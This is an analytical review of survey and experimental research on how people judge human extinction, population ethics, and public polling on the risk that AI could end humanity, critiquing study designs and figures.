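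Among Americans, infertility raised the share from 19% to 29%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If infertility made no difference to people's answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. Whether the result is significant depends on small choices in the analysis, though. The researchers applied a correction that makes the test more cautious, and without it p is 0.043. With the correction, p is 0.04 if the people removed by the ranking step are included and counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The data are consistent with a true rise of about 0 to 20 percentage points in America and 14 to 32 in Britain. Infertility probably raises the share in America too, perhaps by less than in Britain, so it would be wrong to report that the effect exists only in Britain.

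### Reminders and utopias

The salience condition is the study's purest test of framing, because it describes the three outcomes in exactly the same words as the control condition. Below the outcomes, the researchers added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could have a long future, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, but would have none if it went extinct. The reminder roughly doubled the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, from 23% to 50% in Britain and from 19% to 39% in America. Schubert and colleagues conclude that many respondents had not worked out these consequences for themselves, although they could have.

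That is plausible, but respondents asked to consider long-term consequences, with those words in bold, may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Half of the British respondents who saw the reminder still thought the step to near-extinction was the greater loss. They can hardly have overlooked the future, but they may have thought it mattered less than billions of deaths, or expected it to be bleak.

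In the utopia condition, humanity's survival led to a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression. The researchers take the increase of roughly 27 percentage points over the salience condition, in both countries, as evidence that the quality of the future matters to people. But the texts also differ in that humanity does recover from near-extinction in the utopia text, whereas recovery is only possible in the salience text. This makes near-extinction less bad, and so reduces the difference in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Respondents in the utopia condition also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, a loss that would be decisive for someone who cares about achievements more than happiness. The condition therefore can't show which form of the further-loss view people hold.

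In his talk, Schubert called the utopia text a very strong manipulation and said that a milder one might not persuade quite as many people. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, was harsher in comments based on a quick skim. It compared the utopia condition to leading a witness, wondered whether respondents had really been offered other reasonable ways of seeing the matter, and suggested that the result might show only that people aren't extremely resistant to the argument. This is a fair objection to any claim that 77% of people "really" think extinction is uniquely bad, but it doesn't apply to the control result, because the control group didn't read the utopia text.

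None of the conditions tried to shift answers in the opposite direction by emphasising the victims or describing a grim future. When an audience member asked Schubert whether the team had considered a version that emphasised suffering, he said they hadn't. A paragraph about survivors burying 6.4 billion people might have lowered the 23% as easily as the salience text raised it. Until someone tests this, the experiments show that thinking about the future changes people's answers, but not that people would give those same answers after thinking about all the relevant considerations.

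Schubert and colleagues found some evidence that careful thinkers lean towards Parfit's answer. They gave respondents the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, and higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The relationship is weak. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British study, but the coefficient printed beside it (0.15) implies about 1.16. In the American study, the odds ratio and coefficient agree at about 1.2. A one-unit increase in score is therefore associated with perhaps 16% to 23% higher odds of finding extinction uniquely bad. High scorers may also differ from low scorers in education, or in having met these arguments before.

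### Students and people devoted to preventing extinction

Of everyone in the control condition, 24% of the Oxford students and 19% of the British public found extinction uniquely bad, which is hardly a difference. The students' figure rises to 37%, making them look closer to Parfit than the general public, if we leave out the third of them (34 of 99) who gave an unexpected ranking and never reached the question. It's hard to believe that a third of these Oxford students misread three short sentences.

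The existential-risk group answered very differently. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control condition and 95% did when promised a utopia, a difference that chance could easily explain. They already had in mind what the utopia text described. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. Devoting oneself to preventing extinction could also lead one to judge it uniquely bad. The team recruited these people through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Parfit's argument is well known in these circles, so some respondents may have recognised the question and known which answer their friends would give.

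The British respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in online platform, and The Unjournal also doubts that such samples represent the public. This makes 23% a less reliable estimate for Britain, but it does not undermine the comparisons between conditions. The figure was similar in America, and the paper mentions five supplementary studies that support its findings, but the same team produced all of these results. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

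### A 5% risk and a 30% threshold

Coleman and colleagues asked people how much society should do about human extinction. They ran four studies in the United States and one in China between July 2022 and March 2024, with 2,147 people in total. An earlier version, *How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), reported six studies with 2,541 people.

The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The averages were much higher, at 20% in one sample and 15% in another, because some people gave very large numbers. The median in the Chinese sample was 15%, but with only 143 respondents the difference from the Americans was not significant. Coleman and colleagues note that the American median is close to the 6% given by a group of 80 specialists in extinction risk.

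These estimates depend on how the question is asked. In another of the team's American samples, the researchers listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the median was 12%. When an older survey asked people when humanity would go extinct, only 3.1% gave a date within 100 years. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...* reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. Many of them presumably have a religious ending in mind, which needn't mean biological extinction.

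The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for reducing the risk to be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the first American sample, 40% in China, and about 20% in the control groups of two later American studies. In the first American sample, 71% of people gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies they didn't think extinction was likely enough to be the highest priority.

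But 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction *should* be the very highest priority. Since 71% and 63% add up to 134%, at least 34% of respondents must have agreed that extinction should come first while giving numbers that implied it shouldn't. People readily agree that a worthy cause should have priority when they don't have to weigh it against others. When the researchers asked another sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

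A threshold of 30% seems strange under expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A high threshold therefore isn't evidence that people don't care about the future.

A high threshold can still be sensible, because spending should depend on how much of the risk the money would remove. A government that can't do anything about a 5% risk should spend the money on hospitals. Coleman and colleagues asked people whether humanity could reduce the risk, and 92% said it could, at least slightly. But "slightly" could mean almost nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may doubt anyone can identify measures that work.

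### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about the whole world. The researchers expected the comparison to make people realise how much more is at stake in extinction.

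It lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on five current issues, their average answer barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). Coleman and colleagues infer that people don't mainly set their priorities by comparing the risk with a threshold.

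That inference is weaker than it looks, because only about 12% of participants newly met their own threshold for putting extinction prevention first. The intervention reduced the share whose threshold exceeded their own estimate from 75% to 63%. If each of the people who made up that difference had moved one point towards prioritising extinction prevention and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the observed 0.10. A sample of this size can't distinguish either figure from zero. The experiment rules out a large average effect, but the people who newly met their threshold may have changed their priorities accordingly.

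The second experiment had 568 participants, some of whom received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to estimate the chance of an event and the size of its consequences, then multiply the two. They practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method to answer the remaining questions.

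The training again barely changed people's priorities (−0.69 with training and −0.68 without it) or their thresholds. But it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, perhaps because practice with small probabilities made people more careful with large ones. Because estimates fell, the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped for. Participants may not have seen how a lesson about volcanoes applied to extinction, or they may already have been weighing chances against stakes.

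### Unstable judgments and stable priorities

Schubert's team wrote in a 2019 Practical Ethics blog post, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, that people's view that extinction is not uniquely bad is not particularly stable. Coleman and colleagues describe people's priorities as relatively fixed. It may seem odd that a few sentences can double the share who think extinction uniquely bad, while 15 minutes of instruction doesn't change how people rank it among other issues.

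One reason is that the two teams used different kinds of argument. The salience and utopia texts are about the future that extinction would prevent. The city question and the expected value training are about probabilities and numbers of deaths, and a person could understand both without thinking about anyone born after 2100. Neither team tested whether the salience text changes how people rank extinction against health care. If it does, the apparent conflict would disappear.

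They also measured different outcomes, and a person's judgment of how bad extinction would be could change a lot without changing how she wants public money spent. She can decide that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction and still want the next billion pounds to go to hospitals, because patients are ill now, because she doubts the money would reduce the risk, or because she thinks a government owes more to living citizens than to possible ones.

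People's priorities are also less fixed than the two failed interventions suggest. The control groups in those experiments received no argument, and both consisted of Americans recruited through Prolific within about two months of each other. But one group averaged +0.54, favouring extinction risks, and the other averaged −0.68, favouring current issues. That gap of 1.22 points is about 12 times the effect of the city question. The most likely cause is a difference in the questionnaires. The group that favoured extinction risks had just read about a threat that would certainly kill everyone in the world, and their question stated that extinction means everyone being killed. The group that favoured current issues had first estimated how likely extinction was, and their question only gave examples of possible causes. Some difference in the samples or the scoring could also be responsible, because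 the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two studies. If the wording was responsible, mentioning everyone's death changed people's priorities much more than teaching them how to reason about those priorities did.

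## Experiments on creating, losing and replacing future people

If a generation has no children and dies out in comfort, most of the people who might lose anything by it are people who never existed. Whether that counts as a loss is a question in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. Someone who thinks it isn't a loss can still mourn the end of science or of the human family, but can't count the happiness of the unborn as part of what went wrong. Population ethics offers a few rival answers, and a few researchers have asked the public about them.

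Suppose ten people live at +80 on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), where 0 feels neither good nor bad. Their total welfare is 800 and their average welfare is 80. Adding an eleventh person at +60 raises the total to 860 but lowers the average to 78.2, so the world gets better on the total view and worse on the average view. On a third view, the intuition of neutrality, adding her makes the world neither better nor worse. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

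Few philosophers are neutral about adding an eleventh person whose happiness level is −60. The view that it is bad to create unhappy people but neutral to create happy ones is called the asymmetry. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions* that some philosophers have argued that the asymmetry leads to a pro-extinctionist view, because any long future will include some miserable lives and the happy ones would do nothing to offset them. Other philosophers dispute this argument.

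On the total view, extinction loses all the happiness future people would have had, minus their suffering. On the average view, with the average taken over all of history, extinction is a loss only if future people would have been happier than the average person who has ever lived. On the neutral view, no amount of future happiness makes extinction a loss.

### How many happy lives outweigh an unhappy one

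Caviola and colleagues ran nine studies with American opt-in samples, eight through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one through Prolific. They recruited 4,776 people and analysed the answers of 4,191. (The abstract gives 5,776, probably a slip.)

In Study 1a (474 people), half the participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They estimated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other half judged a world where everyone had the same mixture of bliss and torture, and said 75% of each life would have to be happy.

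Because torture may be more intense than falling in love, Study 1c (278 people) used mild feelings and stipulated that the good and bad ones were equally strong, so that an hour of each would cancel out. On average, people still wanted 62% of the population to be happy. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed happiness and suffering equally.

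Study 1b (356 people) varied the intensity of happiness and suffering, using the −100 to +100 scale. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people were sensitive to intensity, but they were only slightly so. When happiness was extreme and suffering mild, people wanted 62% of the population to be happy, although total welfare would be positive with only 1% happy if "mild" means −1, as it does on the scale, or 9% if it means −10. When suffering was extreme and happiness mild, they wanted 82% to be happy, although adding up the scale points would require 99%, or 91% if "mild" means 10. People seem to have started from a comfortable majority and adjusted it, and I doubt that any of these percentages reflects a stable view of how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

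People demand a higher ratio of happy to unhappy lives when asked whether they would act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The figure comes from preliminary work by the same team, and a few very large answers could pull up an average like this. People who are reluctant to create a world containing torture might also still be willing to keep an existing one going.

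### Adding one person

Study 2a (157 people) tested neutrality directly. Participants imagined a million people at happiness level 0 and judged whether adding one more person would make the world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). On average, they rated adding a person at +100 as 5.06 and adding a person at −100 as 3.08. They judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad, which surprised the researchers after Studies 1a to 1c.

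The result has an obvious weakness. A blissful newcomer might cheer up her million indifferent neighbours, and a participant could be counting that. Study 2b (369 people) avoids the problem, because half its participants added the person to an empty world, where she has no neighbours. The ratings became more extreme:

| New person | Added to an empty world | Added to 10 billion people at 0 |
|---|---|---|
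| At +100 | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| At −100 | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The empty-world scenario is the closest these studies come to extinction. Participants compared a world with nobody in it to a world with one happy person, and extinction is the reverse change, from somebody to nobody. On average, they thought the world with the happy person was better. This is evidence that the public isn't neutral, though an average of 5.64 is compatible with a fair number of neutral answers. Some participants may also have seen the lone person as the start of a new population rather than as one good life.

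Neither the total nor the average view fits the whole table. On the total view, a person at +100 adds the same amount of welfare to either world, so the two columns should match. On the average view, she brings the empty world's average to 100 but raises the full world's average by only a hundred-millionth of a point, so the second column should be indistinguishable from 4. Caviola and colleagues suspected that people care about both total and average welfare, and designed their next four studies to separate the two.

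Suffering weighed more than happiness in the first three studies but not in these two. The team suggests this is because people judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. The answer scale may also have contributed, since it has only three steps on either side of "equally good", which gives people little room to say that one person's torment is many times worse than another's bliss is good.

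### More people or happier people

In Study 3a (789 people), participants chose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years and were equally happy, or equally unhappy, but differed tenfold in size. People preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, and preferred fewer unhappy inhabitants at every size. Anyone who cared only about average happiness should have had no preference, because the average was the same in both civilisations.

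The preference for larger happy populations did not extend to very large ones, however. Offered 1 billion or 10 billion happy people, participants slightly preferred 1 billion (3.71, where 4 is no preference), although the researchers had given the civilisations several Earth-like planets and ruled out overcrowding. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Participants' comments suggest that they worried about crowding anyway, which would be scenario rejection. But the preference for the smaller population is consistent with the poster by Coleman and colleagues, in which people chose a longer history over a larger population. Even for the unhappy civilisation, the median ideal size was 100 rather than zero, and Caviola and colleagues wonder whether some participants valued humanity's survival for its own sake.

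Study 3b (825 people) kept total happiness the same and varied the average. Given 4,000 people at +60 or 6,000 at +40 (a total of 240,000 either way), participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier group (2.35 on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for it). Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal when asked, but those who did had the same preference. This preference for better lives over more lives would also help explain why the utopia condition in Schubert and colleagues' experiment changed so many people's answers.

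Studies 3c (461 participants) and 3d (482 participants) tested average happiness against total happiness. Study 3c compared 1,000 people at +100 with a much larger but less happy population. Study 3d compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy. Some participants instead judged unhappy versions, with every plus sign changed to a minus. The researchers told half the participants to go with their first gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. Scores below 4 favour the population with the better average, and scores above 4 favour the one with the better total.

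| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| The same 1,000 plus 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
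| The same 1,000 plus 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| The same 1,000 plus 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Participants would accept a small drop in happiness in exchange for a population a hundred times larger, but not a large drop. They leaned towards a population of 1,000 people at +100 over one of a billion people at +50, even though the larger population has 500,000 times the total welfare.

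In the unhappy half of Study 3d, participants compared two worlds. One contained 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, rated −100. The other contained the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, which raised the average to −95. Participants leaned towards the larger world. Yet when asked in general terms about adding new unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average, the same participants said it was bad (3.31 out of 7). They probably compared the two worlds as wholes, saw that one looked less awful, and did not consider whether the extra 1,000 people should exist.

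### What reflection changed

Telling people to think hard raised every score in that table, moving answers towards the total view. Caviola and colleagues suggest that, on reflection, many people may support something like that view, under which losing a large, happy future would be very bad.

I think that goes too far. In Study 3c, reflection moved people to about the midpoint of the scale. Averaged over the study's five comparisons, their answers rose from 3.36 to 3.91 for happy populations and from 3.65 to 4.00 for unhappy ones. The reflective answers were spread about as widely as if equal numbers had picked each point from 1 to 7, so people who reflected were divided. For the unhappy populations of Study 3d, the change was small enough to be due to chance, and people who reflected still leaned towards adding the sufferers. The instruction to reflect also included a warning not to follow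 the first reaction "blindly", which hints that the first reaction is wrong.

Summing up The Unjournal's evaluations, Reinstein calls the paper a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. In the discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers said that most people have never considered these questions and that their answers are often inconsistent and depend on framing.

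### Is a happy life a reason to have a child?

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) studied neutrality through a more familiar decision, that of a couple with two children who can't decide whether to have a third. Participants read facts and said whether each was a moral reason to have the child, a reason not to, or irrelevant. In two studies, with 232 and 186 Americans, about 74% said that the child having a very happy life would be a reason to have it and that a miserable life would be a reason not to. Between 12% and 15% gave the asymmetric answer, that only the misery matters, and 7% to 9% thought neither fact was relevant.

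Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the question doesn't isolate the child's own happiness. A happy child might delight her parents and siblings. Learning that she will be happy also removes the fear that she will be ill or miserable, but removing a reason against having her isn't the same as giving a reason to have her. A participant who had either thought in mind could record it only by ticking "reason in favour".

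Spears had tested the first of these worries in a later study of 264 people. Telling participants that everyone except the child would be just as well off either way made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know this, which seems far-fetched. His second worry is harder to answer, because no wording tested so far rules it out.

He also points to a discrepancy in the data. When Spears gave each participant a single child whose life would have a quality between 0 and 10, participants were more likely to count a better life as a reason to have the child. But for a life of 10, the best possible, at most about 47% did so. Even in the larger study, fewer than 40 people judged each level, so the 47% is rough. It is still far below the 78% or 79% in the first two studies. Participants in those studies saw the happy life and the miserable life in the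 same questionnaire, and having called one relevant, they may have felt bound to call the other relevant too. Those who saw the miserable life first were less likely to give the asymmetric answer, an effect found mainly among people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepts that the true share of people who find the asymmetry intuitive is almost certainly not a number in his paper. He argues that philosophers defend the asymmetry by saying that everyone finds it intuitive, which is false whether the share is a quarter, a half or three-quarters. This seems right, and for the question of extinction it is enough to know that many people count a happy life as worth creating and many others don't.

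The couple's decision is about whether they have a moral reason to have a child, while the question in Caviola's Study 2b is about which outcome is better. Someone can think that the world would be better with another happy child in it and still deny that this gives any couple a moral reason to have one. The empty-world result is more directly relevant to extinction, which is a question of which outcome is better.

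### Disagreement over totals

The earlier paper *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) found that many participants, though not all, preferred a larger population living good lives if this lowered average wellbeing little or not at all. In one of its studies, as Caviola and colleagues summarise it, 46% ranked a larger population with excellent lives above a population of 10 billion with equally excellent lives, and 35% did so when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. As before, participants were more confident that more misery is worse than they were that more happiness is better, and their comments mentioned overpopulation.

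A British experiment found much more support for maximising total welfare. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) had 115 adults divide a health budget between two groups. In the last part, participants decided whether to bring one of the groups into existence, knowing that spending on its health would leave less money for the existing group. From these choices, the researchers estimated that 63% of people were trying to maximise total welfare and 22% average welfare. (The percentages fit a base of 79 people, not 115.) Just over half also appeared to think that adding people is an improvement only if their health reaches a minimum standard.

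These participants favoured totals, whereas Caviola's leaned towards averages, perhaps because the totals were shown on screen. Allanson and Robson displayed the total, average and minimum level of health next to each decision, so nobody had to calculate them. In Study 3b, fewer than half of participants could tell that two totals were equal, and people are unlikely to be swayed by a total they can't work out. The British task also used a health scale with no negative values, so participants never had to consider lives not worth living.

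### Replacing humans with something happier

Suppose 8 billion humans each have a welfare of +40. They stop having children, nobody suffers for it, and 20 billion beings of another kind, each with a welfare of +60, take their place. Total welfare rises from 320 billion to 1,200 billion and average welfare from 40 to 60, so the replacement is an improvement on both the total and the average view. It is not an improvement on the neutral view, under which neither the newcomers' happiness nor the absence of later humans counts for or against it.

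If the newcomers lived at +30 instead, the two views would disagree, because the total would still rise, to 600 billion, but the average would fall to 30. Studies 3a and 3b suggest that most people would give more weight to the newcomers being happier than to there being more of them, since participants no longer preferred larger happy populations once these reached the billions.

So far, a point of welfare has counted equally for the newcomers and for us. Suppose someone gives the newcomers' welfare half the weight. If their average welfare is again +60, their weighted total is 600 billion, still well above the humans' 320 billion, but their weighted average is 30, below the humans' 40. She would then favour replacement if she cares about totals and oppose it if she cares about averages. Replacement no longer raises the weighted total once the weight falls below about 0.27, or the weighted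 average once it falls below about 0.67. A modest preference for humans is therefore enough to make someone who cares about averages oppose replacement, while someone who cares about totals would need a strong one.

None of these experiments tested that step. Caviola's participants compared populations of people, Spears's considered a couple's third child, and the British participants allocated health care to human patients. Their answers don't show how much weight people would give to a happy machine, and whether people grant AI any moral standing is a separate question. The civilisations in Studies 3a to 3d also arose on an empty planet, so participants who preferred the happier one did not thereby agree that it should replace ours. The British experiment comes closer, since the existing group lost something to the newcomers, but that group was not replaced.

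## Opinion polls on extinction by AI and on building superintelligence

More than a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct, but hardly any of them consider AI a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% called extinction by AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The share who called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue was 25%.

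That leaves about 2% who did both. On these rounded figures, roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, against 5% or 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether they named AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. The "don't care" in the title is harder to justify, because voters could name only two issues, and someone who thinks no politician can stop AI has good reason to vote on rents or hospitals instead. Coleman and colleagues similarly found that Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues.

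Other pollsters have reported figures from 4% to 73%. In September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

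Most of the older polls come from three organisations. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction and how likely they thought it was. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked its own questions within weeks. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported a Public First poll on superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. The same year, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name likely causes of extinction. Text in quotation marks in the table is the pollsters' own wording.

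| Poll | What respondents judged | Time span | Answers counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | None | Very or somewhat concerned | 20,810 US adults, then 1,000 US citizens | 46% both times |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How likely AI was to end the human race | None | Very or somewhat likely | 1,000 US citizens | 44% |
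| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI was to cause human extinction | 10 years; 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 2,444 US adults | 9%; 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which listed cause of extinction was most likely | None | AI | 2,444 US adults | 4% |
| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | The chance that a superintelligence causes human extinction | 100 years | Above 10% | US adults | 22% |
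| Rethink Priorities, summer 2024 | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 100 years | AI or robots, written in unprompted | 1,452 British adults | 9% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, via Android Central, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | None | Very or somewhat likely | 1,770 US adults | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | None given | Likely | 3,008 US registered voters | 27% |
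| Politico, via The Blaze, September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity | None given | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 2,064 US adults | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern about a "potential threat to human survival" | None given | Concerned | Americans | 73% |

### Likely, possible or risky

The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% are compatible, because a person can think extinction by AI is a significant risk without thinking it is likely. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction by AI in the next decade above 10% (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Suppose a voter agrees with him and settles on 12%. She would answer "no" to The Argument because 12% is not likely, but "yes" to Politico because a 12% chance of everyone dying is surely a significant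 risk.

News reports of the Politico poll blurred the differences between its answers. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) added the three answers together and reported in its headline that 63% of Americans believed in the probability of an AI apocalypse. The summary under the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds chose a stronger one. Only the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain clearly predicted it.

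The Yahoo and YouGov figure has a different problem: many people probably take "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it". On that reading, 53% is the share who can imagine AI destroying humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Since these shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to believe together.

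"Destroy" is also vaguer than "make extinct". Jerry Hildenbrand, the Android Central columnist, writes that he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He mentions extinction in passing, but then describes a dystopia of scams and false information that many people would survive.

### Deadlines and scales

In April 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was likely to end the human race. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% thought this was likely in the next 10 years and 22% in the next 50. The two polls were too close together in time for opinion to have halved between them. Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov set no deadline, so its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Deadlines clearly matter, since extending the period from 10 to 50 years more than doubled the share in Rethink Priorities' own sample.

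The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities left "slightly likely" out of its figure, while YouGov included "somewhat likely", which someone with only a faint suspicion could choose. Nobody has tested how much of the gap comes from the deadline and how much from the answer options.

Results within a single poll can differ when one question describes likelihood in words and another in numbers. Dupont and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that a superintelligence was built in the next thirty years, and 40% thought it likely that it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. But only 22% put the chance that a superintelligence would cause extinction within 100 years above 10%. A respondent could consistently give the first answer and still put the chance of extinction below 10%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence, a 60% chance that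 it then tries to destroy us and a 40% chance that it succeeds, her estimate of extinction is about 7%.

Rethink Priorities mentions an earlier American survey of its own in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Coleman and colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction this century from all causes. The two medians are inconsistent, since the risk from all causes includes the risk from AI. Different people answered the two surveys, but naming a cause probably raised the estimates. Coleman's team also got a higher figure, 12%, from a sample that saw examples of possible causes.

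YouGov's respondents made the same mistake when asked how concerned they were. Early in the questionnaire, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, and 53% about a pandemic causing it. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it.

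### What people mean by "concerned"

YouGov's 46% is one of the more robust figures in the table, because a revised poll produced the same result. After criticism of its first poll, the company put the question about pausing AI development after the questions on extinction, dropped one about AI overtaking human intelligence, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did), and listed AI alongside eight other causes.

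A stable poll result can still be hard to interpret because, as Rethink Priorities points out, "concerned" can mix how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be, and how anxious they feel about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, 72% said little or not at all.

Concern also didn't always match perceived likelihood within YouGov's poll. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers look forward to it. For a worldwide inability to have children, the closest item on the list to painless extinction, 36% thought it likely and 31% were concerned. More people were concerned about nuclear war, but more also thought it likely, so these results don't show that people mind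 painless extinction less.

The word "threat" may have raised Quinnipiac's figure of 73%, because a person can be concerned about a threat to human survival while expecting humanity to survive. In the poll cited by Truthdig, 55% worried that AI could eventually "threaten" the existence of the human race, also a higher figure than YouGov got when it asked about AI ending the human race. But Quinnipiac published its poll three years after YouGov's, in a month when AI researchers' warnings were widely reported, so the word may not explain the whole gap.

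### Choosing from a list and filling in a blank

In Rethink Priorities' American poll, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. This is compatible with 22% thinking extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, because a respondent who gives AI a 20% chance and nuclear war 25% has to pick nuclear war. At least 18% of the public must have thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely without picking it as the most likely cause.

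In the British survey, Rethink Priorities gave people three blank spaces instead of a list. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37% and AI in 9%. When YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. People chose fewer causes from YouGov's list than they wrote in the blanks, which should have lowered every YouGov figure. The figure for climate change was lower, at 38%, but the figure for AI was higher. Rethink Priorities suggests that people either find extinction by AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or had already thought of it but were afraid of looking silly.

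### Has opinion changed?

The gap between Rethink Priorities' 9% and Politico's 63% is poor evidence that fear has risen, because almost everything about the two questions differs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has better evidence, since it compares the company's own figures from 2023 and 2026. The share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A change in wording would probably have moved both groups, so liberals most likely did become more worried. The Politico poll shows a similar but smaller divide, with 72% of the left and 61% of the right seeing at least a moderate risk.

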